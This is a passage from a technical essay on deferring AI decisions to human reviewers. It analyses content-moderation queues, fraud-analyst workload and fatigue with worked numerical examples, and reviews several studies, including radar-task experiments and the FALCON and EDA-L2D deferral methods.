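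Thresholds on average harm can also choose the wrong posts for review. If one kind of post is harmful half the time and each error causes a loss of 1 per period, its average harm is zero, so it looks like the ideal borderline case, and r is 0.5. In another kind, 10% of posts cause a loss of 10 per period if the platform keeps them, and the other 90% cause a loss of 2 per period if it removes them. The average loss is 1.0 from keeping these posts and 1.8 from removing them, so the AI keeps them and appears more confident than it does in the borderline case. But r is 1.0, so a review prevents twice as much loss as it does for a borderline post.

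Lykouris and Weng measure the rule's performance by its regret, the average loss per period beyond that of an idealised benchmark. The benchmark has the same number of reviewers, but arrivals and staffing are known in advance and admitted posts suffer no loss from waiting. Its loss still includes the AI's mistakes on posts that reviewers can't reach, so regret measures only the extra loss from not knowing the future and from having a queue.

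If the platform sends every post to reviewers, or none, regret can grow in proportion to the longest lifetime of a post. With the congestion-aware rule, regret grows roughly with the square root of that lifetime. If posts stayed in view 100 times as long, the guaranteed limit on regret would rise about tenfold, while the loss from an uncorrected error would rise a hundredfold. The rule therefore comes closer to the benchmark, relative to that loss, as post lifetimes increase. No deterministic policy can avoid square-root growth in every setting.

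The guarantee describes how regret grows rather than how large it is on a given platform. It weakens as the number of kinds increases, and when the benchmark can use reviewers who come on duty much later. In simulations, Lykouris and Weng's rule did substantially better than rules that ignore congestion.

All this assumes that the platform knows how harmful each kind of post tends to be. If it has to learn this from reviews, it may never learn about the kinds it does not review. In one of their examples, the queue of text posts is always longer than the queue of videos, so reviewers never reach a video. The AI therefore treats videos as harmless on average and keeps them all, although 95% are harmful. The remedy is to reserve one place in the queue for a post whose review would improve the AI's later decisions, and to review that post first. Alves and colleagues recommend a similar use of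 capacity, giving fraud analysts some random cases. A bank or platform should therefore not plan to fill every place with the cases that offer the largest immediate gain.

### Accuracy at full capacity

In all of these calculations, a reviewer is as accurate at full capacity as at a tenth of it. Fatigue is often one of the reasons for limiting workload. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), which proposes a way to defer to several experts without training a new model, calls workload control important for avoiding mistakes from fatigue and overwork. Nguyen and colleagues write that they can't guarantee an overworked expert's accuracy, and their slides list as a limitation the assumption that human performance is static. They suggest tracking each expert's accuracy in real time but leave this to future work.

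Lykouris and Weng go further and assume that a review always reveals the truth. Suppose instead that moderators are right on 90% of all posts. For the long-lived posts, 30% of which are harmful, a review then leaves an expected loss of 0.1 per period and saves 0.2 instead of 0.3, so the rule should admit them only while ten or fewer posts are waiting, not 15. For the posts of which 5% are harmful, the AI's error rate is lower than the moderators', so reviewing them increases the expected loss, yet the rule still admits them when the queue is short. The AI also learns from the moderators' incorrect decisions as if they were correct.

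This assumption is especially questionable under the congestion-aware rule. Whenever posts arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the rule keeps a queue waiting and leaves reviewers no idle time, so they may hurry.

If accuracy stays constant up to the cap, as in the first fraud example, assuming fixed accuracy is harmless because the estimate is correct at every load that can occur. A merchant should not assume that such a constant range exists, since there was none for accuracy on the brain and spine scans.

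The assumption is also harmless if load hardly varies. If every analyst reviews 40 purchases each day and the merchant measured their accuracy at that load, the estimate is right even if their accuracy would differ at 20 or 60. DeCCaF's requirement that each analyst receive an exact number of cases means that analysts review some alerts that the model would decide better, but it keeps the load constant as long as the bank does not change the numbers from day to day. An upper limit lets the load fall on quiet days, and accuracy measured on those days may overstate accuracy on busy ones.

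The policy may still choose the right cases when workload lowers the analyst's accuracy. On the normal day in the earlier table, her advantage over the model is at least 12 points on each of the 40 deferred purchases. If handling 40 purchases lowers her accuracy by five points on every one, the ranking stays the same and she still beats the model on each, but the merchant gets 4.4 extra correct decisions instead of the expected 6.4. If the heavy load lowers her accuracy much more on some kinds of purchase than on others, the ranking may change, and the policy will then defer some of the wrong purchases.

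The cap may still be too high. If reviewing 30 purchases a day didn't reduce her accuracy, a cap of 30 would give 5.1 extra correct decisions, more than the 4.4 she achieves with 40. DeCCaF can't identify the better cap, because the capacity matrix is an input and the solver treats every place in it as equally good.

The period covered by the cap also matters. A limit of 40 purchases a day allows all 40 to arrive in the last hour of a shift. Alves and colleagues similarly note that a workload balanced over a month can still be uneven from day to day. Hourly batches would prevent such bursts, but an analyst who had a quiet morning could not use the spare capacity in the afternoon.

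## Choosing how many and which cases to send

If an analyst becomes less accurate as her queue grows, the merchant has to choose how many purchases to send her rather than treat the cap as a given. If he knows how accurate she is at each load, he can compare every possible number and pick the one that gives the most correct decisions.

### One batch of 200 purchases

Suppose a batch contains 200 purchases, ranked from the hardest for the model to the easiest. The model's chance of being right on the k-th hardest purchase is

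a(k) = 0.55 + 0.002k

which rises from about 55% to 95%. If the analyst receives n purchases, her chance of being right on each of them is

h(n) = 0.95 − 0.001n

The reviewer is right on about 95% of purchases if she gets only a few, and on 75% if she gets all 200. At any given load she is equally accurate on every purchase, so the merchant should send her the ones the model is most likely to get wrong. If h(n) is her accuracy when she gets n purchases, and a(k) is the model's probability of being right on purchase k, the expected number of correct decisions is n × h(n) plus the sum of a(k) over the purchases left to the model.

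| Policy | Purchases sent | Analyst's accuracy | Expected correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides everything | 0 | – | 150.2 |
| Assume that the analyst is always 95% accurate | 200 | 75% | 150.0 |
| Send purchases until analyst and model are equally accurate on the next one | 133 | 81.7% | 167.9 |
| Send the best number | 100 | 85% | 170.1 |

A merchant who assumes the analyst is 95% accurate sends all 200 cases to the analyst, because the model is never more accurate than that. He expects 190 correct decisions but gets 150, slightly fewer than he would get without an analyst.

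Regular audits would lead the merchant to the policy of sending 133 purchases. Suppose he starts by sending all 200, and an audit finds that the analyst is right on 75%. He then sends only the purchases on which the model is at most 75% accurate, which are the hardest 100. This is the best number to send, but the next audit finds that the analyst is right on 85%, so he sends 150. After that he sends 125, and the number eventually settles at 133, where each audit confirms the figure he already uses. In the first fraud example, where all the purchases were alike, the same procedure alternated between sending everything and sending nothing. Settling at 133 may be worse, because the merchant no longer has any sign that something is wrong.

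The audits mislead him because they measure the analyst's average accuracy, while his decision should depend on how much sending one more purchase changes the total number of correct decisions. She has an 81.7% chance of being right on the 133rd purchase and the model has an 81.6% chance, so sending it to her gains almost nothing. But it also lowers her accuracy on the other 132 purchases by 0.1 percentage points, which means 0.13 fewer correct decisions on average.

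In general, sending the n-th purchase changes the expected number of correct decisions by about

h(n) + n·h′(n) − a(n)

where h′(n) is the slope of the accuracy curve, which is negative if load lowers accuracy. The analyst's chance of being right on the added purchase is h(n), and the model's chance is a(n). The middle term is the change in her correct decisions on the whole queue. The best number is the one at which the gains and losses cancel:

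h(n) + n·h′(n) = a(n)

With the curves above, this becomes 0.95 − 0.002n = 0.55 + 0.002n, so n is 100. On the hundredth purchase, the analyst is right 85% of the time and the model 75%. Her ten-point lead just offsets the loss of 0.1 points on each of 100 purchases. On the 110th, she would still lead by 84% to 77%, so the standard rule would defer it. The model should keep it, because sending it would gain 0.07 correct decisions and lose 0.11.

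The loss on the other purchases works like c(x), the standard rule's penalty for using the analyst's time, and equals ten points in this batch. Queueing researchers have long used similar penalties for delay. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, weigh the benefit of one more diagnostic test against the delay it causes for others. In *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of people who check AI drafts, the penalty for using a reviewer's time must equal the extra waiting that a little more review causes. Penalties for lost accuracy are less common. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models when a system should pass cases to people, but it assumes those people are always right and leaves accuracy that falls as the backlog grows to future work.

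Once the merchant knows the best number, he can get the same result from a cap. With a cap of 100, he sends the hardest 100 purchases even if he still believes that the analyst is 95% accurate. He needs the curve only to choose the cap. The choice doesn't have to be precise, since a cap of 80 or 120 would give 169.3 correct decisions instead of 170.1.

### Why small adjustments can miss the best number

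The marginal condition can hold at more than one number of purchases, or the merchant can reach a peak that is not the highest. Suppose the analyst is 95% accurate with up to 60 purchases, because she has time to look up each customer's history. Between 60 and 80, she gradually stops doing this and her accuracy falls to 85%, where it stays for any larger number.

With the same model as before, sending 60 purchases gives 170.5 correct decisions and sending 80 gives 167.7. A merchant who raised the cap in small steps would see the total fall after 60 and go back to that number. But once the analyst has switched to her quicker method, sending more purchases does no further harm, and sending 150 gives the highest total, 172.6. To find this maximum, the merchant has to calculate the total for every possible number of purchases.

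People may also be less accurate when they have too little work. In *Mixed-Initiative Nested Classification by Optimal Thresholding* (2011), Hyun, Faied and colleagues studied a machine that answers "true", "false" or "unknown" and passes the unknown cases to a person. They assumed that the person is most accurate at half of full workload and no better than guessing when idle or fully loaded. Under this assumption, a person whose accuracy peaks at 90% would be right on 80% of cases at a quarter of full workload and 64% at a tenth.

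On the rising part of such a curve, h′(n) is positive, so each added case improves the reviewer's decisions on all the others. The policy should then send some cases on which the model is more accurate than the reviewer. The calculation by Hyun and colleagues also had several local optima, so the answer depended on where their search began.

The shape of the curve comes from the Yerkes–Dodson law, a rule in psychology that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal, not from measurements of reviewers. Radiologists reading the brain and spine scans showed no sign of this pattern, since their error rate was lowest on the lightest shifts. A merchant would need evidence from his own analysts before sending them extra purchases just to keep them busy.

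### Ranking cases and searching over the load

Raghu and colleagues ranked eye photographs by a triage score, which is the doctors' expected error on an image, given the effort available for each deferred image, minus the algorithm's expected error. The images with the highest scores went to the algorithm. To decide how many to send it, they calculated the total error for each possible share of the images and chose the share with the lowest total.

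Doctors alone were wrong on about 5.5% of the images, the algorithm alone on 4%, and the best division of work on about 3.5%. The division reduced errors because the algorithm made none on roughly 40% of the images, where doctors could add nothing, and because the remaining images each received more opinions. The published figures don't separate these two causes. In the actual test, the triage score also used the predicted error of a single doctor, so the ranking stayed the same whatever share of images went to doctors, and only the number of opinions per image changed.

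Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, give a method for choosing how many and which cases in a batch to send to a reviewer whose errors depend on load. The method treats missed positives and false alarms separately, so the designer needs two curves showing how the reviewer's sensitivity and false-positive rate (one minus specificity) vary with load w.

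Let p be the model's probability that a case is positive, and let a miss cost M and a false alarm cost F. If the model decides the case, it chooses the cheaper answer, so its expected cost is

min{p × M, (1 − p) × F}

If the reviewer decides it at load w, the expected cost is

p × (1 − sensitivity(w)) × M + (1 − p) × FPR(w) × F

where FPR is the false-positive rate. The referral index R(p, w) is the model's expected cost minus the reviewer's, or the saving from referring the case when the reviewer has w cases in total. The method can also add a fixed charge for each referral.

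Kaza and colleagues prove that, for a given load w, the best policy refers the w cases with the highest indices. If the model decided the whole batch, the total cost would be the sum of its expected costs on each case. Referring a case at load w reduces that total by the case's index, so referring the w cases with the highest indices reduces it most. Choosing 10 cases out of 20 therefore requires sorting 20 indices rather than comparing 184,756 possible sets.

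The proof holds only for a fixed load, because every index depends on the load. To find the best load, the method repeats the calculation for each permitted load w, adds up the w highest indices and keeps the load with the largest sum. It recalculates the reviewer's error rates for all the referred cases each time, so the sum includes the harm that an added case does to the others. In the batch of 200 purchases, where both kinds of error count equally, the index is h(n) − a(k). The 100 highest indices add up to 19.9, the difference between 170.1 correct decisions and the model's 150.2.

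### Measuring people at a radar screen

Kaza and colleagues tested the method on a simulated radar display. Participants clicked on moving objects, read details such as speed, altitude and weapons, and followed a decision tree to label each object hostile or non-hostile. Someone who follows the tree without mistakes catches 87% of hostile objects and wrongly labels 4.6% of the others as hostile.

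To measure the load curves, Kaza and colleagues gave 28 people 24 two-minute rounds, each with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. Each load came up six times, in random order, and participants could rest between rounds. The researchers then estimated sensitivity and the false-positive rate at each load and drew straight lines between the estimates.

The researchers excluded ten of the 28 participants for completing less than 55% of the objects. Anyone who took more than about 21 seconds per object would have fallen short. The curve for the remaining 18 therefore describes only people who can keep up, and it is probably flatter than the curve for the whole group. A merchant can't exclude slow analysts, because they will also receive purchases to review.

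When a round ended, the software randomly labelled each unfinished object hostile or non-hostile, with about a 50% chance of each. The measured curves therefore reflect both how accurately people decide under pressure and how many objects they leave undecided. Kaza and colleagues could roughly reproduce the curves by assuming that everyone needs 12 seconds per object and follows the tree without mistakes.

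| Objects in two minutes | Finished at 12 seconds each | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or 9 | All | 87% | 5% |
| 12 | 10 | 81% | 12% |
| 15 | 10 | 75% | 20% |

At a load of 15, participants would make about one error on the ten objects they finished, and the coin tosses for the other five would add 2.5. In this model, the whole decline comes from lack of time. The measured values are within ten percentage points of the model's predictions. That is a loose fit when the predicted fall in sensitivity is 12 points, so participants may also have made more mistakes on the objects they finished. But running out of time is enough to explain most of the curve.

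Kaza and colleagues acknowledge that they used the coin toss for convenience, and a working system would have a better fallback. Their automation has its own, simpler decision tree, which catches 81% of hostile objects and has a false-positive rate of 18%. If it labelled the five unfinished objects as accurately as it labels objects on average, sensitivity at a load of 15 would rise from 75% to 85%, and the false-positive rate would fall from 20% to 9%. The true benefit would be smaller, because the policy refers the objects the automation is least certain about.

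A merchant can let the model decide any purchase that the analyst hasn't opened by the deadline. Overloading her would then do much less damage, and he would set the cap too low if he relied on a curve from an experiment that labelled unfinished cases at random. *Dynamic Estimation of Mental Workload and Operator Accuracy* (Seraj, Mahajan and Le Ny, 2025) used a similar radar task with 14, 18 or 22 aircraft in two minutes, and again labelled unfinished aircraft at random. If someone needed 12 seconds per aircraft, 12 of the 22 would be labelled this way.

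### Which objects benefit most from a person

In the experiments, the penalty was 12 for missing a hostile object and 8 for a false alarm. These penalties and the 12-second model determine the referral index for objects to which the automation assigns different probabilities of being hostile.

| Probability that the object is hostile | Automation's expected cost | Index at a load of up to 10 | Index at a load of 15 |
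|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.17 | −1.05 |
| 40% | 4.80 | 3.96 | 2.64 |
| 80% | 1.60 | 0.28 | −1.15 |
| 90% | 0.80 | −0.64 | −2.09 |

The index is highest at 40%, where the automation's two possible answers have the same expected cost. This is below 50%, the point where the automation is most uncertain, because a miss costs more than a false alarm. *Decision Referrals in Human-Automation Teams*, a 2021 conference paper by the same researchers, gives conditions under which a policy should simply refer the cases nearest 50%: both errors cost the same, half of all cases are positive, and the reviewer uses the best possible cut-off. A fraud queue meets neither of the first two conditions, so a merchant who ranks purchases by the model's uncertainty may send the wrong ones for review.

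The choice of cases also depends on the reviewer's own errors. At a light load, the policy gains from referring an object with a 5% chance of being hostile but not one with a 90% chance, even though the automation is more certain about the first. A person following the tree misses 13% of hostile objects and wrongly labels only 4.6% of the others as hostile, so her review adds little when an object is almost certainly hostile.

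The ranking of the objects can also change with the load. With up to ten objects, the one at 80% has a higher index than the one at 5%, but with 15 objects it has a lower index. A policy that ranks the objects once and then decides how many to take from the top can therefore choose the wrong set.

As the probability rises, the index climbs to a single peak and then falls, so the objects with the highest indices always lie in one band of probabilities. With up to ten objects, a person does better than the automation if the probability is between 3% and 83%. With 15, the band shrinks to between 15% and 68%. The system in Murić and Minton's *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) also uses a band. It accepts or rejects the confident cases automatically, sends those between two thresholds to a person, and sets the thresholds by balancing accuracy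 against the amount of review. With a load curve, the best thresholds also depend on how much work the rest of the batch creates for the reviewer.

### What the comparison tested

In a second experiment, Kaza and colleagues compared two policies with 15 new participants, of whom 14 gave valid data. They prepared 12 batches of 30 objects and applied both policies to each batch, for a total of 24 rounds in random order. The automation decided the objects that a policy did not refer.

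The index policy used the full method with the load curves from the first experiment. The other policy, blind allocation, used the same curves to choose a single load of seven objects for all rounds, and then picked the objects at random.

The index policy had clearly lower costs. A paired t-test, which compares each participant's results under the two policies, gave t = 25.61, far beyond what chance could produce. This value measures how consistent the advantage was, not how large. The average cost gap between the policies was nearly seven times the gap's standard deviation across participants. One reason for this consistency is that the automation, which always follows the same tree, decided more than 20 of the 30 objects in nearly every round, so much of the total cost didn't depend on the participant.

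Kaza and colleagues also report a "worst-case" comparison, with t = 4.99. As printed, it adds one standard deviation to the cost of blind allocation and subtracts one from the cost of the index policy. That widens the gap in favour of the index policy, so it isn't a worst case, although the description may simply contain a mistake.

The experiment is good evidence that a system should choose cases by the likely benefit of review. It doesn't show that modelling load is worthwhile, because both policies used the load curves and gave people similar amounts of work. The index policy referred between 70 and 100 objects over 12 rounds, or six to eight per round, and rarely more than nine at once. Under either policy, a person who needs 12 seconds per object would nearly always have finished in time, so overload was rare.

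Showing the value of the accuracy curves would require comparing the index policy with one that ranks objects in the same way but assumes that people are as accurate at any load as at a light one. That second policy would probably do badly, because it would refer every object with a probability between 3% and 83%, which could be many more than anyone can label in two minutes. But a designer could prevent this by capping referrals at ten, a limit that follows from the time per object and needs no accuracy curve.

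### A constant load

Kaza and colleagues compared varying and constant loads in a simulation. They drew 25 random sets of costs and abilities and generated 2,000 batches of 20 cases for each set. One policy searched for the best load in every batch. Another, static allocation, always sent the same number of cases, chosen to give the lowest average cost. It still picked the cases with the highest indices. A third policy sent a constant number of randomly chosen cases.

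The policy with a varying load had a cost at least 15% lower than random choice in all 25 settings. Static allocation did almost as well, so finding a good load and then choosing the right cases for it mattered more than varying the load. This was true even though the simulated reviewer was very sensitive to load. Her discriminability was between 2 and 3 when she had almost nothing to do, and fell linearly to zero when she received all 20 cases.

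Kaza and colleagues attribute this to the best load varying little from batch to batch, and they expect a larger gap where it varies more. A real merchant may have twice as many purchases on one day as on another, so it is worth checking how much a constant policy would lose under those conditions.

Suppose batches contain 100, 200 or 400 purchases, the model's accuracy ranges from 55% to 95% in every batch, and the analyst has the same time for each batch. The merchant uses two fixed numbers from the analyst's curve, a cap of 100 purchases and her accuracy of 85% at that cap. He sends her the purchases on which the model is at most 85% accurate, hardest first, until he reaches the cap.

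| Purchases in the batch | Best number to send | Correct decisions at the best number | Number sent under the fixed rule | Correct decisions under the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66 | 88.4 | 75 | 88.2 |
| 200 | 100 | 170.1 | 100 | 170.1 |
| 400 | 133 | 326.8 | 100 | 325.2 |

The best number of purchases to send doubles between the smallest and the largest batch, yet the fixed rule never loses more than two correct decisions. In the largest batch, sending the purchases just beyond the cap would bring only a small net gain because it would harm decisions on the rest of the queue.

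He needs both the cap and the accuracy figure. If he used the cap but assumed that the analyst was 95% accurate, he would send her the entire smallest batch and get 85.0 correct decisions instead of 88.2. On a quiet day the whole batch fits within the cap, so only the accuracy figure keeps him from sending too many cases.

A constant load may also avoid the stress and fatigue that changes in workload caused in research cited by Kaza and colleagues, whose method does not account for this effect. To choose the load, the merchant can apply the search to the model's scores from past batches, average the expected cost at each load and pick the load with the lowest average. He already has those scores in his log, and the only new information he needs is the accuracy curve.

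### Accuracy that depends only on load

The method assumes that a reviewer's sensitivity and false-positive rate depend on how many cases she receives, but not on which ones. If swapping one case for another changed her accuracy on the rest, the designer could not rank cases by their individual indices and would have to compare whole sets of cases.

The radar task suited the assumption well. Kaza and colleagues selected objects that all required four or five steps in the decision tree, so they were about equally difficult for people. A person who applies fixed rules also has little room to become stricter or more lenient. A fraud analyst has no decision tree to follow, and the purchases that are hard for the model are often hard for her too.

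To see what this can cost, return to the batch of 200. Suppose the analyst's accuracy also depends on the purchase, and is

0.85 + 0.001k − 0.001n

on the k-th hardest when she receives n. At a very light load, she would be right on about 95% of a random sample, so a merchant who calibrated on such a sample would draw nearly the same curve as before. He would send the hardest 100 purchases and expect her to be right on 85. She would be right on 80, and the total would be 165.2 instead of 170.1. A quarter of the expected gain over the model alone would be missing.

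With these numbers, 100 is still the best number to send, so the mistake affects only the forecast. It could also affect the choice if the analyst did much worse on some hard purchases than on others. The merchant can reduce this risk by measuring the analyst's curves on purchases like those the policy defers, with a similar share of frauds, since a change in that share may move her cut-off.

Kaza and colleagues also treat each batch as independent of earlier ones. Their participants could rest after every two-minute round, which was meant to prevent fatigue. An analyst who takes one batch after another has no such pause. If her accuracy falls with cumulative workload, as Zhang and colleagues assume, the best number of purchases to send her in a batch depends on how many she has already handled and how many are still to come.

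## Spreading deferrals over a shift

Suppose three purchases arrive one after another, and the merchant's model has an 80% chance of being right on the first, 50% on the second and 60% on the third. The analyst tires quickly, so she has a 95% chance of being right on the first purchase deferred to her, 75% on the second and 55% on the third, whichever purchases they are.

A policy that defers whenever the human reviewer is currently better than the model sends her the first two purchases and leaves the third to the model. The expected number of correct decisions is 0.95 + 0.75 + 0.60 = 2.30. If the model keeps the first purchase instead, she is fresh for the second, with a 95% chance of being right, and has a 75% chance on the third. This raises the expected total to 0.80 + 0.95 + 0.75 = 2.50.

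Both policies send her two purchases, so a cap of two would not have prevented the mistake. The first policy uses her best attention on a purchase that the model would probably have judged correctly.

### The price of fresh attention

The merchant can find the best policy by working backwards from the last purchase. At the third purchase, the best choice gives 0.95 expected correct decisions if the analyst has handled none before it and 0.75 if she has handled one. If she has handled two, the best choice is to leave the purchase with the model, which gives 0.60. The same calculation one step earlier gives 1.70 for the last two purchases if she has handled none and 1.35 if she has handled one. Sending her the first purchase therefore gains 0.15 expected correct decisions now and loses 0.35 later.

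In general, the policy should defer a purchase when

p − a ≥ V(n) − V(n + 1)

where p is her chance of being right on it, a is the model's chance, and n is the number of purchases she has already handled. V(n) is the expected number of correct decisions on all later purchases under the best policy, if she has handled n by then. The right side is the price of her fresh attention.

Saving her attention has no value at the last purchase, because no others follow it. Under the better policy, her lead over the model is 15 points on both the first and third purchases, but only the third is worth sending to her.

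Working backwards requires some idea of what is still to come. In the morning, a merchant doesn't know the afternoon's purchases, so he has to estimate V from past or simulated shifts.

### How FALCON learns when to defer

The method that Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, called FALCON, learns from simulated sessions. After a short warm-up, the simulated human's accuracy follows

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k(ρ − m)))

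where ρ is the number of cases handled, w_peak and w_base are the highest and lowest accuracy, k sets how steep the decline is, and m is the point at which half of the decline has happened. In their second example, applied to a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% after about three cases and falls towards 50%, with k = 0.09 and m = 50. It is about 92% after 20 cases, 72.5% after 50 and 53% after 80.

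A neural network receives each image and the number of cases the human has handled so far. It then either leaves the image to a classifier or sends it to the human. The reward is 1 if the resulting answer is right and 0 if wrong.

The network learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by the reward. The training program simulates many sessions, each with random images and a random fatigue curve. Part of the network predicts the reward remaining from each point in a session, as V does in the formula above. When a choice leads to more reward than predicted, the program makes that choice more likely in similar situations, but limits how much the policy can change in one update. It then repeats the process with new sessions simulated under the changed policy.

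The designer also sets lower and upper limits on the share of images sent to the human. For a coverage of about 40%, Zhang and colleagues set these limits at 55% and 65%. The program raises a penalty on deferring if the policy defers too much, and a penalty on not deferring if it defers too little. Nguyen and colleagues had found that one fixed penalty could push a policy to defer everything or nothing, so FALCON adjusts its penalties throughout training. The limits apply to the average over many sessions, so a merchant with exactly 40 review places would still need a hard cap.

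FALCON does not observe whether the human's earlier answers were right, so it can't detect when an analyst tires unusually fast. It has to rely on what worked across all the curves in training.

### When a fixed threshold does as well

In FALCON's simulation, the human's chance of being right depends only on how many cases she has handled. If she handles 48 cases in a session, her expected number of correct answers is w(1) + w(2) + … + w(48), regardless of which cases they are or when they arrive. The best policy is therefore to choose how many cases to defer and send her those on which the model is weakest. In the opening example, those are the second and third purchases.

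Suppose 100 purchases arrive in random order during a shift, and the model's chance of being right on the k-th hardest is 0.55 + 0.004k. The analyst's accuracy follows the curve from the second example.

| Policy | Purchases sent | Expected correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst decides everything | 100 | 72.1 |
| Model decides everything | 0 | 75.2 |
| Send a purchase whenever she is currently better | About 60 | About 84 |
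| Send every purchase on which the model is less than 74.5% accurate | 48 | 86.4 |

No policy can do better than 86.4 here, even one that knows the order of the purchases in advance. The policy that tracks her current accuracy does worse than the fixed threshold because it sends her many easy purchases early in the shift.

The merchant sets the threshold by comparing the reviewer's accuracy on the n-th purchase she receives with the model's accuracy on the n-th hardest purchase. On the 48th, she is right 74.5% of the time and the model 74.2%. The model is more accurate on the 49th, so he defers 48 purchases. He had to stop earlier when her accuracy depended on load, but here an additional purchase doesn't lower her accuracy on the earlier ones.

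He still needs the accuracy curve to set the threshold, but he doesn't need a policy that plans ahead. Planning ahead helps when he can't predict the mix of purchases. If each shift is a random sample of the usual purchases, the number below the threshold typically varies by about five, and a fixed threshold loses only about a tenth of a correct decision compared with perfect foresight. It would lose more if some shifts were much harder than others, as might happen during a sale. He could then lower the threshold whenever her count is higher than usual for that point in the shift.

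The argument fails if fatigue affects some kinds of purchase more than others, because it then matters which ones she sees while fresh. It also fails if she recovers during the shift.

### What the FALCON tests measured

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from four image collections: small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), images of colon tissue (Chaoyang), microscope images of mouse bone (MiceBone) and photographs labelled with emotions (Flickr10K). A session has 200 images on CIFAR-100 and 100 on each of the others. They compared FALCON with four methods that assume the expert's accuracy is fixed. Two are from Madras and colleagues and from Mozannar and Sontag, and the other two adapt to a new expert using a sample of that person's answers.

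Their summary measure is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which is the system's average accuracy across coverage levels from 0% to 100%. The last three rows below use CIFAR-100, with every method trained on the same kind of fatigue it is tested on.

| Test | Best other method | FALCON | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 3.0 |
| Chaoyang | 83.2 | 84.1 | 0.9 |
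| Flickr10K | 63.3 | 64.4 | 1.1 |
| MiceBone | 84.6 | 86.1 | 1.5 |
| Nearly constant accuracy | 78.8 | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| Normal fatigue | 73.1 | 76.9 | 3.8 |
| Rapid fatigue | 67.4 | 72.4 | 5.0 |

In the rapid-fatigue test, accuracy falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps. When the methods were not retrained for each kind of fatigue, FALCON's gains in the last three tests were about 2.5, 4.6 and 4.2 points.

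The pattern suggests that modelling fatigue helps more when people tire faster, but the simulation makes it hard to tell why FALCON performs better. If two policies each defer 60 images in a session and the test applies the same counter to both, the human's expected number of correct answers is the same, so neither policy can gain by using her while she is fresh. At equal coverage, FALCON's advantage must come mainly from leaving the classifier with images it gets right, or from having a better classifier to begin with. Some could also come from keeping the number of deferrals more even from session to session.

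Separating these causes would require a comparison with a policy that ranks images by the same classifier's confidence and defers everything below a fixed threshold. None of the four rival methods is such a policy. Zhang and colleagues did test whether memory alone explains the gain by giving one rival method the same kind of memory layers as FALCON. This improved the rival at high coverage but made it worse at low coverage, and FALCON outperformed it throughout.

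The simulated decline is also much steeper than those in studies of people at work. On CIFAR-100, the training curves fall to a floor of 40% to 50%, with half of the decline in the first 50 to 100 images. The English mammogram readers showed no clear fall in cancer detection over 200 cases. In the test where human accuracy stayed nearly constant, above 80%, and the classifier alone was right on 65% of images, no mixture of the two did better than sending every image to the human.

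In one test, Zhang and colleagues used a decline measured in a 1997 study of mammogram reading, where the share of cases that radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. They applied this decline to a simulated reader of colon images, and FALCON again did best. However, the radiologists may have become stricter about which cases to recall, and so raised fewer false alarms, as readers did in Norway. The simulation treats the decline as a loss of accuracy on every kind of image.

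The simulated humans are also equally likely to err on an easy image and a hard one. Real analysts often struggle with the same purchases as the model, so the gain from sending them the cases the model handles worst would probably be smaller. Zhang and colleagues list the lack of tests with real people and the assumption that every case is equally tiring as limitations.

### Accuracy that follows the clock

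Mou and colleagues assume a different cause of the decline in their method, EDA-L2D. In their experiments, the expert's accuracy depends on how many images have come up so far in the session, including those the model keeps, so deferring less does not preserve that accuracy.

This assumption reverses the advice in the opening example. Suppose the analyst is 95% accurate when the first purchase arrives, 75% when the second does and 55% when the third does, whether or not she has received any of them.

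| Policy | If accuracy falls with each case handled | If accuracy falls with time |
|---|---|---|
| Send the first two purchases | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Send the last two purchases | 2.50 | 2.10 |

If the reviewer's accuracy falls with time on shift, saving her for later means using her when she is less accurate, so the merchant should defer whenever she is currently better than the model. If her accuracy falls with each case she reviews, he should defer fewer cases early in the shift. He can't distinguish these effects from a log in which everyone works at the same pace, because hours worked and cases reviewed rise together. He can distinguish them with the earlier experiment, which sets separate random caps for morning and afternoon.

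EDA-L2D comes in two versions. One learns a separate deferral score for each position in the session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the session from image to image. This network also takes as input whether the expert's last checked answer was right. The system can check the expert's answers only on images it defers, so this input stays the same while the model handles images itself.

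Mou and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Three real annotators had each labelled 200 of the photographs in sequence. Simulated experts followed the annotators' accuracy curves, each compressed to 50 steps. Mou and colleagues compared both with standard learning to defer, which ignores time.

| Annotator's curve | Standard method | Recurrent EDA-L2D | Gain in points | Gain without feedback |
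|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect, then a collapse | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| One brief lapse mid-session | 91.5% | 93.7% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Decline in the second half, partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. The version with a separate score for each position, which never receives feedback, did about as well as the recurrent network. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from learning during training when the expert would be accurate. Mou and colleagues draw the same conclusion for experts whose accuracy follows the curve seen in training.

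They then replaced the simulated answers with the three annotators' real ones. This addresses a weakness of FALCON's tests, since real people err more on difficult images. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last could be due to chance. But the training curves came from these same 200 answers, so the policy had learned that the second annotator would lapse around the middle of the session and was tested on the same lapse. A fairer test would use a second session by the same person.

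Some of the robustness tests suggest what could happen in such a session. In one, the expert's accuracy dropped by 15 points for five steps, at a point where it had not dropped in training, and the recurrent version's gains during the drop shrank to 2.4, 0.7 and 0.2 points. Feedback helped more then, adding between 0.2 and 0.6 points. Another test ran the session for ten steps beyond the training length. The recurrent version did 1.6 points worse than the standard method when the third annotator's accuracy was ten points lower than expected.

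Mou and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of feedback. A system that stops deferring to a tired expert gets no new answers from her to check, so it can't detect when she recovers. They suggest sending her an occasional case to test whether she has.

### How much drift the evidence contains

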